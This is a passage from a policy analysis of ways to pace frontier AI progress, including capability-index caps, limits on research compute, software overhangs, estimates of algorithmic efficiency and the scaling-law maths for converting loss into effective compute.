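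A regulator could also use the index without making it a cap. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project published in August, suggests controlling how companies divide their compute. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, and it would have to publish the code and results of that research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including private research on capabilities.

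Nobody knows in advance how much this would slow progress. Lifland and colleagues therefore recommend that the government learn to measure frontier capabilities reliably and use the results to adjust the minimums. They mention the ECI as a possible measure and would ideally include some private benchmarks, which would be harder for developers to game. Outside evaluators could run the tests on internal models.

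Suppose the government wanted the best score to rise by no more than five points a year, but the score rose by eight. The government could raise the minimum share of compute for customers from 70% to 72%. This would cut the share left for private research from 5% to 3%, a 40% reduction. If scores rose too slowly, the government could lower the minimum again.

This arrangement resembles the suggestion under Nardo's post to adjust a compute limit as economists adjust for inflation. A three-point error in the index could make a cap block the wrong model, but here it would make the allocation slightly wrong, and the government could correct that at the next review. The delay in getting scores, which arrive only after training, also matters less than under a cap because they would guide the next period's allocation and not the decision about a particular model. The weakness is that a single unexpected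 jump in capability could be over before any adjustment took effect.

### How much computation per answer

A capability score depends on how much computation the model may use for each answer. A reasoning model can work on a problem for seconds or hours, try it many times, or divide it among several copies of itself. Pretraining loss doesn't have this problem, because the model makes one prediction for each token.

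A fairly typical gain for a reasoning model would be to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI by using a hundred times as much computation per answer, with no change to its parameters. By Epoch AI's figures, that gain is equivalent to about 13 points on the index, or roughly a year of progress at the frontier.

A weaker model can catch up with a stronger one by generating more tokens. When Sonnet 5.5 came within two points of Opus 5.5, it used more output tokens per task than any other model Artificial Analysis had seen.

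*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that scores depend heavily on the prompt, the surrounding software and the computation allowed, and that these often differ from how people use the models in practice. Aigazine reports that Epoch AI's index now uses each model's best result across all settings. That makes sense for tracking what models can do, but it is a problem for a cap, because a released model could exceed the limit without changing if someone tested it at a higher setting and got a better result.

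A benchmark score can also depend on the configuration in which a model is tested. For Kaplan's AECI figures, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, and the different configurations could account for some or all of the gap. A cap of 178 would have blocked Fable 5.2 and permitted GPT-6.2 Astra, possibly only because of how they were tested.

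The simplest remedy is to fix a budget per task, but each way of measuring it has a drawback:

- Tokens are easy to count, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.
- A budget in dollars treats large and small models more fairly. But as prices fall, it pays for more thinking, so a model that was under the cap one year could be over it the next.
- A budget in FLOP would stay constant, but the evaluator would need to know details of the model's architecture that companies usually keep secret.

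A fixed budget can also rank models misleadingly. Consider two imaginary models that benefit from extra computation to different degrees:

| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 147 | 141 |
| $10 | 149 | 149 |
| $100 | 151 | 157 |

A cap of 145 at a budget of $1 would block Model A and permit Model B. But Model B is stronger at $100 per task, which an AI company using it for research would probably be willing to spend. If the purpose of a cap is to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, the evaluator should test with the budget of a wealthy developer, not an ordinary customer.

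A more complete rule would set a score limit at each of several budgets. With limits of 148 at $1, 152 at $10 and 155 at $100, Model A would pass at every budget and Model B would fail only at $100. A regulator could then permit Model B for ordinary use but restrict how much computation it could use per task. Enforcing that restriction would require monitoring how the company ran the model after training, including on its own premises.

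Testing would be expensive at the top of the curve. If each of the index's 41 benchmarks had 500 tasks, running every task once would cost about $2 million at $100 per task, which a leading company could easily afford, but about $200 million at $10,000 per task. Beyond some point, evaluators would have to test a small sample of tasks or extrapolate from cheaper runs. A developer with enough spare chips could go further up the curve than any evaluator had.

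## The case for restricting research inputs instead of model strength

Limits on effective compute, loss and benchmark scores restrict how strong a model a developer may train or use, but they leave the developer free to look for better methods. Several writers at the AI Futures Project think model strength is the wrong thing to limit. They would restrict the resources that go into research, chiefly computing power, so that developers make fewer discoveries.

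Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that pacing works much better if it slows research instead of only delaying training runs. If research continues at full speed, unused methods build up into what he calls a "software overhang", also known as an algorithmic overhang.

### How an overhang builds up

Suppose that, in the earlier example where efficiency triples and physical compute doubles each year, a regulator freezes effective compute at 10^26 FLOP for two years.

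1. At the start, the developer's efficiency multiplier is 1, so it may train a model with 10^26 physical operations.
2. Its researchers keep running small experiments, which the cap allows. After a year the multiplier is 3, and after two years it is 9. The developer can now reach the ceiling with a ninth of the original operations.
3. Meanwhile its computing power has quadrupled. With its best methods and all its hardware, it could train a model with 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, but the cap still holds it to 10^26.
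4. The cap lapses. The developer trains one very large model over a few months and makes up most of the two years at once.

That 36-fold jump combines a factor of nine from the algorithmic overhang with a factor of four from unused hardware. The jump might be smaller in practice, because methods that work in small experiments sometimes work less well in large runs. A developer that breaks the rule can make the same jump before the cap lapses.

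A rival outside the agreement could also gain the overhang by stealing the algorithmic methods behind it. If the rival could afford a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, its model would be well below the ceiling with its original methods. With the stolen methods, the model would have an effective compute of 1.8 × 10^26, nearly twice the limit for a developer that obeys the cap. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the US lead in AI "functionally illusory" if China or another state can gain much of that lead overnight by copying algorithmic secrets.

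A cap on raw compute creates less overhang than a cap on effective compute. Under a raw-compute cap, developers put each algorithmic improvement straight into their next model, so capability keeps rising and only hardware accumulates. An effective-compute cap counts those improvements toward the limit, which makes it tighter but also means that unused improvements accumulate along with the hardware. Larsen and colleagues expect OpenAI's proposed loss limit to create slightly less overhang than a cap on general capabilities, because post-training could continue.

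### Larsen and Dean's plan

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) offers the most concrete alternative. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The companies would then move compute from capabilities research, the work that makes models more capable, to other uses such as serving customers and safety research.

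Each company would keep a log of every job on its chips, with the hours it took, the type of chip and who ran it. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, after converting different chips to a common unit. The totals might look like this, in an example that Larsen and Dean made up for illustration:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
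| Capabilities, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In a longer version on the plan's website, published under the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the totals every two weeks. Each report would include an estimate of its error rate and describe perhaps 30 of the projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. They admit that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They think auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6%.

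Anthropic has already published a snapshot of how it allocates its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

### How much delay a 15% cap would buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. (An intelligence explosion is a period of rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems improve AI.) They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. The extra year would be time to put something more durable in place, such as one of the international agreements that the AI Futures Project and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted.

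Any such estimate assumes something about how much research slows when it has less compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses this equation:

pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

- F is the current level of capability, and φ(F) is how productive AI systems of that level make research.
- K is the company's total compute, and x is the share that goes to capabilities research.
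- ε is the elasticity, which sets how strongly the pace responds to compute.

Gan, an economist, assumes that ε is 1/2, so the pace varies with the square root of research compute. Halving the share cuts the pace by 29%. Parrack's figures imply nearly the same relation, since a company with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival might do research about 1.9 times as fast.

By this rule, a company that went from 66% to 15% would do research at 48% of its former pace. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and the period from the automation of coding to AI that outperforms top experts lasts 18 months. The cut would stretch that period to about 27 months. This nine-month delay is close enough to Larsen and Dean's figure to make their figure plausible, though Gan's elasticity is also an assumption.

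A fixed share of a growing total also grows. If total compute doubles every six months, 15% of it will exceed the amount that 66% originally represented after about 13 months. The cap therefore delays the growth of research compute by about a year instead of stopping it. A much longer delay would require a share that kept falling.

Gan's results also cast some doubt on whether slowing research is the best way to free up compute for safety. In the baseline scenario, a company takes the extra safety compute from customers and uses much of it early, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research lowered the probability by less than one further percentage point. These probabilities follow from assumed levels of risk and are not forecasts. The result also depends on how much compute research already uses. Above a research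 share of about 64%, Gan finds that it is better to take the compute from research, and one leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending did not go to serving paying customers.

### What counts as capabilities research

Capping capabilities research requires defining it. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition under which cutting capabilities compute would substantially slow AI progress, even if companies relabeled their work to avoid the cap. They also want reasonable experts to largely agree on how the definition classifies a given activity.

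Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all of these aims. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because companies could use the remaining compute to improve safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power, as well as information about what the models can do. They therefore exempt "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", but would drop either exemption if it proved too hard to judge.

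When proponents of restricting research inputs are unsure about an activity, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let useful capabilities work escape the restrictions. They think the boundary is too fuzzy to identify exactly which activities will improve capabilities.

Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research because the same experiment can serve both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and then made chatbots much more useful. A tool for diagnosing why a model misbehaves may also help developers train a better one. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. Applied literally, this rule could leave little safety research outside the cap.

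An effective-compute cap requires judgements about the reference recipe and the measure of performance, but a regulator can make those once and apply them to everyone. Under a research cap, auditors have to keep judging new projects. Lifland and colleagues designed their August proposal to avoid this by requiring companies to publish their safety work, so that auditors could check for publication instead of deciding what was safety research. A company would have little reason to label valuable capabilities work as safety research, because its rivals could then read it.

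### How much compute new methods need

Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. That is reasonable only if important discoveries usually need a lot of compute, and the best evidence suggests that many don't.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett chose methods that the developers had actually used, rather than the most cited ones. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original research paper and estimated the speed of the hardware. Barnett then examined how many of the innovations would have fit under various caps.

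About half of the algorithmic innovations studied would have been possible with no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half would also have been possible on eight H100s, Nvidia chips that companies often install eight to a server. The experiments behind the transformer took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

Nine of the 36 methods needed a negligible number of operations. Many of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers didn't need to train a model to check the quality of the result. Some still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, for example, which spreads a model's training across many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. A limit of eight chips would have blocked it, but a limit on total chip-hours, as in Larsen and Dean's plan, would hardly have restricted it.

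Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Caps at that level might slow research.

The study probably understates how much compute research takes. It counts the experiments reported in published papers, but not the earlier failures and trials or the later full-scale tests. It also leaves out secret methods and post-training. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner, so some methods could have been developed with less compute.

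These results are a stronger objection to a ceiling on individual experiments than to Larsen and Dean's cap. Under a 15% cap, a company with 100,000 H100s could use 15,000 of them for research, enough to run 1,875 eight-chip experiments at a time. It could still run any experiment in Barnett's catalogue, but the cap would reduce how many ideas it could try, including those that fail, which Barnett couldn't count.

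Compute also becomes more important to research as AI automates more of it. People did most of the work behind Barnett's 36 innovations, and a compute cap doesn't limit how long people can think. AI systems that do research run on the same chips as the experiments, and Larsen and Dean count this computation as capabilities work. Their cap would therefore restrict the number of AI researchers as well as experiments.

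### Overhang under a research cap

Capping research compute also creates an overhang. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that companies could move their compute back to capabilities research and cause a spike in progress. If a company raised the share of its compute used for that research from 15% back to 66%, its research compute would immediately rise 4.4-fold, and by Gan's rule its research would go about twice as fast.

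But this would be a jump in research speed, whereas an algorithmic overhang allows a jump in capability, because the company would still have to make the discoveries it had missed. If research ran at half speed for two years in the earlier example, the efficiency multiplier would reach 3 instead of 9, so there would be much smaller gains to apply at once or for a rival to steal.

The comparison also depends on the purpose of the delay. Even if capabilities eventually returned to their old trend, a government would have had two more years to pass laws, and companies two more years to improve security against theft. Safety researchers might gain less. Lifland and colleagues value time with capable AI systems because those systems can help with safety research and with improving institutions. If an effective-compute cap held models at today's level for two years and then gave way to a sudden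 jump, researchers would have very little time with the dangerous models. A slower climb would give them more time at each level.

### Combining the limits

An effective-compute cap and a research cap can work together. Larsen and colleagues, for example, would add a limit on algorithmic progress to OpenAI's loss limit.

Restricting research inputs as well would make an effective-compute cap easier to sustain. Under the earlier cap of 2x a year, developers would have to cut the physical compute in their largest runs by a third each year. If research slowed to half speed, efficiency would grow only about 1.7x a year instead of 3x. Developers could then increase physical compute by about 15% a year under the same cap, so the permitted runs would not become small enough to hide easily.

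An effective-compute cap could fill a gap left by a research cap, which does not limit the strength of any particular model. Under a research cap alone, a company that made an unexpected breakthrough within its 15% could still train a model far stronger than anyone had planned for.

Another possible addition is a longer version of Amodei's wait before a company uses a new model for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo consider lags measured in months. With a nine-month lag, a company that finished training a model in January could not use it to build the next one until October. They think a research cap is about as good as a lag, or slightly better. Leaving political feasibility aside, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has longer-term benefits.

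Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, would also combine several kinds of limit: limits on inputs, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and speed limits on progress itself. Leicht expects input limits to be popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but writes that they "seem fairly easy to game". An effective-compute cap that rose on a schedule would be a speed limit on progress.

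IFP, a US think tank, proposes waiting for evidence of danger before restricting anything. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that level, policymakers would give it incentives to move compute and staff from that work to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. This would avoid slowing research that turned out to be harmless, but the government would have to notice the danger in time.

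Lifland argues that nearly all of these schemes need audited records of compute. Auditors must confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports, and that the company has no other chips. An effective-compute cap needs the same checks, because a developer could otherwise keep its declared models under the limit and train a stronger one on unmonitored chips.

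## Whether efficiency gains convert to one compute figure

An effective-compute cap treats every improvement in method as worth a definite multiple of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the usual version of this assumption as

C = A · T

where C is an index of AI capability, T is training compute and A is the efficiency multiplier. Nobody can observe A directly. Researchers infer it from whatever improvement is left over once they have accounted for extra compute, much as economists infer technological progress from growth that labor and capital don't explain.

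*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of how fast A grows that range from 3x to 60x a year. If the assumption held, careful researchers should arrive at similar figures.

### Estimates of annual efficiency gains

The 3x figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x. The estimate excludes gains from post-training.

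*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets 6x using benchmark scores instead of loss. A cruder method in its appendix tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach a given score. This gives a median of about 10x, with individual results from 2x to 400x.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) applied much the same method to models from 2023 to 2025, using scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. Scher fitted a separate line for each of 12 score levels. The slopes ranged from 2.1x to about 30,000x a year. The median was 16x, and an average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57x.

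A commenter argued that this wide spread showed the method was unreliable, and attributed it to models like Grok 3, whose developer had apparently compensated for inefficient methods by using a lot of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another suspect model, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The commenter still expected the compute needed for one score to fall about 13-fold over the following year, close to Scher's forecast of 20-fold.

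Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and offers a best guess of 10x a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. At the low end, Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a rate of 2.1x from experiments on individual methods. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at about 1.6x a year when data and model size stay fixed.

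| Estimate | Gain per year | Measure of performance | Gains included | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | Loss | Pretraining, mostly architecture | 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3x | Loss | Pretraining | 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | Benchmarks | Pretraining and some post-training | Up to 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 10x | Judgement based on several studies | All training | Recent years |
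| Scher | 16x–60x | Benchmarks | All training | 2023–2025 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Benchmark scores reflect post-training, and the later studies cover the years when reasoning models appeared. Scher's compute figures mostly include only pretraining, but the scores come from each model's highest reasoning setting, so some of the measured gain comes from compute the figures omit.

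In one of Scher's checks, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model seven and a half months older, with about a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a training efficiency gain of roughly 40x a year. But the newer model cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens for each answer.

Scher also distinguishes catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat what another model has already done. It can be very fast, because followers can train on the leader's outputs and know that the goal is achievable. Distillation, for example, greatly reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, but it doesn't let a developer surpass the best model with the same compute.

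A cap on leading developers needs the frontier figure, which is harder to get because it depends on how well an old recipe would have performed at a scale nobody tried at the time. The catch-up figure matters more for enforcement, since it shows how soon a small hidden cluster could reproduce a model the cap was meant to prevent. Scher's 16x–60x estimates only catch-up.

Even the studies of loss rely on weak statistics. Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could have badly biased their result, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of their estimate. Anson Ho, who led the study and wrote Epoch AI's review, accepts that the objection may be devastating. Efficiency does vary between models. On mathematics benchmarks, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language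 Model Development?* (2026) finds a 186-fold gap in model-specific efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

### The effect on permitted compute

If a cap lets effective compute grow 2x a year, each year's allowance of physical compute is 2/e times the previous year's, where e is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. The table starts from an allowance of 10^26 FLOP.

| Annual efficiency growth | Allowance as a share of the previous year's | Allowance after three years (FLOP) |
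|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 125% | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 2.1x | 95% | 8.6 × 10^25 |
| 3x | 67% | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 6x | 33% | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10x | 20% | 8.0 × 10^23 |
| 16x | 12.5% | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| 60x | 3% | 3.7 × 10^21 |

At 1.6x, developers could keep increasing the size of their training runs, but at 60x, the largest run still legal after three years would be small enough for 20 A100 chips to finish in a week at full theoretical speed.

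Under an effective-compute cap, a regulator would measure each model as it arrives, so it wouldn't have to pick a row in advance. But its choice of measure would largely determine which row applies. If it used pretraining loss, the allowance would probably shrink at roughly the rates in the second and third rows. With benchmark scores, the allowance could shrink several times faster for the same developers and models.

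### Gains that grow with scale

The equation C = A · T also assumes that a method has the same efficiency multiplier in small and large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to show how this can fail. A mixture of experts might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10^20 FLOP, but four times as efficient at 10^25. Its multiplier would then depend on the size of the run used to measure it.

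The main evidence that this happens comes from Gundlach and colleagues. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of language model before the transformer, at a range of small sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for an early style of transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. A larger exponent means that loss falls faster with scale, so the transformer's advantage grows as models get larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

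A short derivation shows how the multiplier behaves. Write R for the reducible loss, the part of the loss above the floor E. Suppose that the reference recipe follows R = A·C^(−a) and the new recipe follows R = B·C^(−b). (A is now the constant in the scaling law, as in earlier sections.) A new model trained with C operations has the effective compute at which the reference recipe reaches the same R:

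C_eff = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a)

Dividing by C gives the efficiency multiplier:

m(C) = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the multiplier is the same at every level of compute, C. With exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for the early transformer, the multiplier grows as C^0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

Apparent progress can therefore continue without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers built with the same recipe and steadily growing compute. The models' efficiency multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary transformers.

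The choice of reference family greatly affects how much growth a cap permits. Suppose a cap lets effective compute double each year and a developer never changes its training recipe. The developer may double its physical compute each year if the reference family consists of similar transformers, but may increase it by only about 69% a year if the family consists of LSTMs. After five years, it could train with 32 times its original compute in the first case and about 14 times in the second.

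This problem affects a fixed ceiling based on loss much less. A lower loss means higher effective compute on any reference curve, so changing the reference family changes the number attached to each model but never which of two models ranks higher. A regulator who switched families could convert the ceiling to the new scale and still block the same models. Such a conversion would not fix a growth cap, because the distance between one year's limit and the next depends on the slope of the reference curve.

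#### How much of past progress depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 to two changes whose benefits grew with scale. At the compute budgets typical of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimate a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM:

- Moving from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for 352x.
- A better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data accounts for 3.7x. It would have made almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP.
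- Everything else they counted accounts for only 2.6x.

For small runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total efficiency gain might have been about 20x over 11 years. That is 1.3x a year, compared with 2.1x a year for large runs.

They also found that improvements overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from the changes they tested predicts a 21.7x gain on small models, but the changes together achieved 7.9x. Nardo's 2023 proposal would have multiplied a model's training footprint by a factor for each major innovation, which on these figures could overstate effective compute almost threefold.

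These results need some caution because the largest transformer had 29 million parameters and, as Epoch AI points out, the conclusions about large runs extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. An earlier abstract by Gundlach and colleagues also gave a total of 6,930x, about twice the current figure. The gain from mixtures of experts may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant 2x, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies that put it at 7x or 20x and find that it grows with compute.

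#### Two ways to calculate a year's gain

Davidson accepts that many gains depend on scale but thinks the effect on measured progress is small if companies compare models that are only a few months or a year apart. The argument again uses invented figures. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, using better methods. There are two reasonable ways to calculate the gain:

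- The company can take the 2026 model as it is. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, so the gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3x.
- The company can train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that one, so the gain is 2.5x.

Davidson guesses that companies use the first method. Davidson asks whether AI could improve itself explosively without more hardware, and the second figure is the relevant one for that question. It is also closer to what a regulator needs to predict the effect of a cap, because a strict cap would stop training runs from growing.

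This suggests that the earlier calculations for a 2x cap overstate the cuts needed in physical compute. They assumed that efficiency would keep tripling each year while physical compute fell by a third. But if some of that tripling came from larger runs, it would slow down once runs stopped growing. Suppose that efficiency triples in a year when compute doubles, and that gains depend on scale as strongly as they did between LSTMs and early transformers. At constant compute, efficiency would then grow by about 2.4x a year, and developers could stay within the cap by cutting physical compute by about 13% a year instead of a third. The true figure is probably between the two, since gains over a recent reference recipe may depend less on scale.

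Forethought similarly concludes that if most past gains required larger runs, a hard cap on the raw compute used in a run would hold back capability for longer than the 3x figure implies, and there would be less need to restrict research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a burst of discoveries under a cap would add little to capability until the cap rose. The discoveries would still add to the overhang, and when developers scaled up again, capability could jump by more than small experiments had suggested.

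### Tests of individual methods

Sanderson and colleagues tried to sort particular methods into compute-dependent ones, which need scale, and compute-independent ones, which don't. Using nanoGPT, a simple open version of OpenAI's GPT-2, they trained a compact model with about 50 million parameters and a full model with about 110 million. They added one method at a time and trained for 50,000 steps. They measured the gain as the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model took.

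| Method | What it does | Compact model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Shares part of the calculation that relates tokens to each other | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some of the earlier ones | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| FlashAttention | Rearranges the same calculation to suit the chip's memory | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Layer normalization | Rescales values inside the network to steady training | 1.84x | 1.42x |
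| Rotary embeddings | Encode the relative positions of tokens | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| The last three together | | 3.48x | 1.80x |

Sanderson and colleagues classify the first two methods as compute-dependent. Both lowered efficiency in the compact model and left it roughly unchanged in the full one. A regulator who tested sparse attention only on the compact model would have concluded that it halved efficiency.

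The compute-independent methods helped at both model sizes, which supports the paper's argument that limits on hardware can't stop all progress. But their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, these methods would help a leading model very little, though two sizes are far too few to establish a trend.

The experiment also trained the larger model for only a twelfth of the roughly 600,000 steps that full training would have taken. The results for the full model are hard to reconcile with the method, because both compute-dependent techniques reached a lower loss than the unmodified model and so, by the stated definition, should have shown gains of at least 1x. Correcting this would make the improvement with scale look larger.

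### Gains from data

Better data may have contributed more to efficiency gains than better algorithms have, and it is harder to convert to compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the two using a published model recipe and a public training dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from 2025. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection of pages that a trained classifier selected as likely to improve a model.

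Patel and Han then trained models with recipes from some years on data from others, at several scales up to 10^19 FLOP. This let them measure how 2025 data affects a 2019 recipe, and the reverse. At the largest scale, better data was equivalent to 12.0x the compute and better recipes to 3.7x. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since a statistical model that adds their effects explains 88% of the variation in scores.

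The gains are nearly independent, so it is reasonable to multiply them, which gives about 44x over six years, or 1.9x a year. That is below even the 2.1x a year that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for much larger runs, although their figure leaves out data. The low rate is consistent with small runs missing much of the benefit of new methods.

#### Why loss could not settle the comparison

Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They could not use loss on a fixed text because they also varied the training data, and a model is better at predicting text that resembles its training data. If the test text came from pages popular on Reddit, for example, a model trained on OpenWebText would have an advantage that had little to do with its general ability. Gundlach and colleagues left datasets out of their experiments for the same reason.

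The benchmarks made the results noisier, so Patel and Han repeated some runs with different random starting points.

The same difficulty would affect any regulator who calculates effective compute from loss. An improvement in data counts toward the cap only if it lowers the loss on the regulator's test text. A dataset rich in worked explanations could make a model much better at answering questions while barely changing how well it predicts computer code. In Patel and Han's experiment, data was the larger source of efficiency, so a loss-based cap could undercount the biggest part of the gain. A benchmark-based measure would capture more of it, but the multiplier would then vary with the subjects tested. *Is there "Secret Sauce'' in Large Language Model Development?* estimates the compute gains from industry-wide algorithmic progress at 7.5-fold, or 11-fold for mathematics alone.

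#### Whether the result holds for large models

Patel and Han doubt that data would matter as much at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen data, while a large model can absorb lower-quality text without much harm. Strict filtering may also leave so little data that the developer has to repeat it many times. They also think 3.7x undervalues work on recipes, much of which made very large runs possible by keeping training stable across thousands of chips.

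If they are right, gains from filtering shrink with scale while gains from architecture grow, so a regulator could not correct for both with a single adjustment. Small tests would overstate the efficiency of a developer's largest runs if its advantage lay in data, and understate it if its advantage lay in architecture.

Epoch AI suggests that data still matters in large models. If methods improved 10x a year, they would have improved a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems far too much for the models' architectural differences to explain. Scale-dependent gains could explain part of this, but capabilities also rose during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks better data explains that rise more easily.

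### Errors in the conversion

Even with an agreed reference recipe and a perfectly stable multiplier, turning a loss into compute magnifies small errors. The inverted scaling law is

C_eff = (A/R)^(1/a)

Taking logarithms gives

ln C_eff = (1/a) · (ln A − ln R)

so a small change in R changes the estimate by

ΔC_eff / C_eff ≈ −(1/a) · ΔR / R

A 1% error in reducible loss therefore shifts the compute estimate by about 1/a per cent. Published exponents vary a good deal:

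| Exponent a | Effect of a 1% error in reducible loss |
|---|---|
| 0.154 | 6.5% |
| 0.093 | 11% |
| 0.067 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 20% |

A 1% error in reducible loss can be a much smaller percentage of the measured loss, because reducible loss is only part of the total. In the earlier worked example, the new model's loss was 0.900 and the floor was 0.6, so its reducible loss was 0.3. A 1% error in that is 0.003, or a third of a per cent of the measured loss, but with a = 0.1 it moves the compute estimate by 10%. By Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's figures, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.003 about every seven weeks before February 2026 and about every week afterwards.

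An error of 10% or 20% in compute is tolerable, since developers' own estimates of efficiency differ by far more. Errors in the reference curve can change the estimate more than that. If the regulator in the example set the floor at 0.5 and changed nothing else, the estimate would fall from 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to about 10^24. But a regulator who changed the floor would also refit the curve. If the refitted curve still passed through the two largest reference models, the estimate would be 1.4 × 10^25, a much smaller error.

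The exponent causes most trouble when the new model is far beyond the reference family. Suppose that the curve is known to be right at compute C₀, the size of the largest reference model. A small error in a then changes the estimate by approximately

ΔC_eff / C_eff ≈ −(Δa/a) · ln(C_eff/C₀)

A 10% error in the exponent shifts the estimate by about a quarter if the new model's effective compute is ten times C₀, and by a factor of roughly three if it is 100,000 times C₀.

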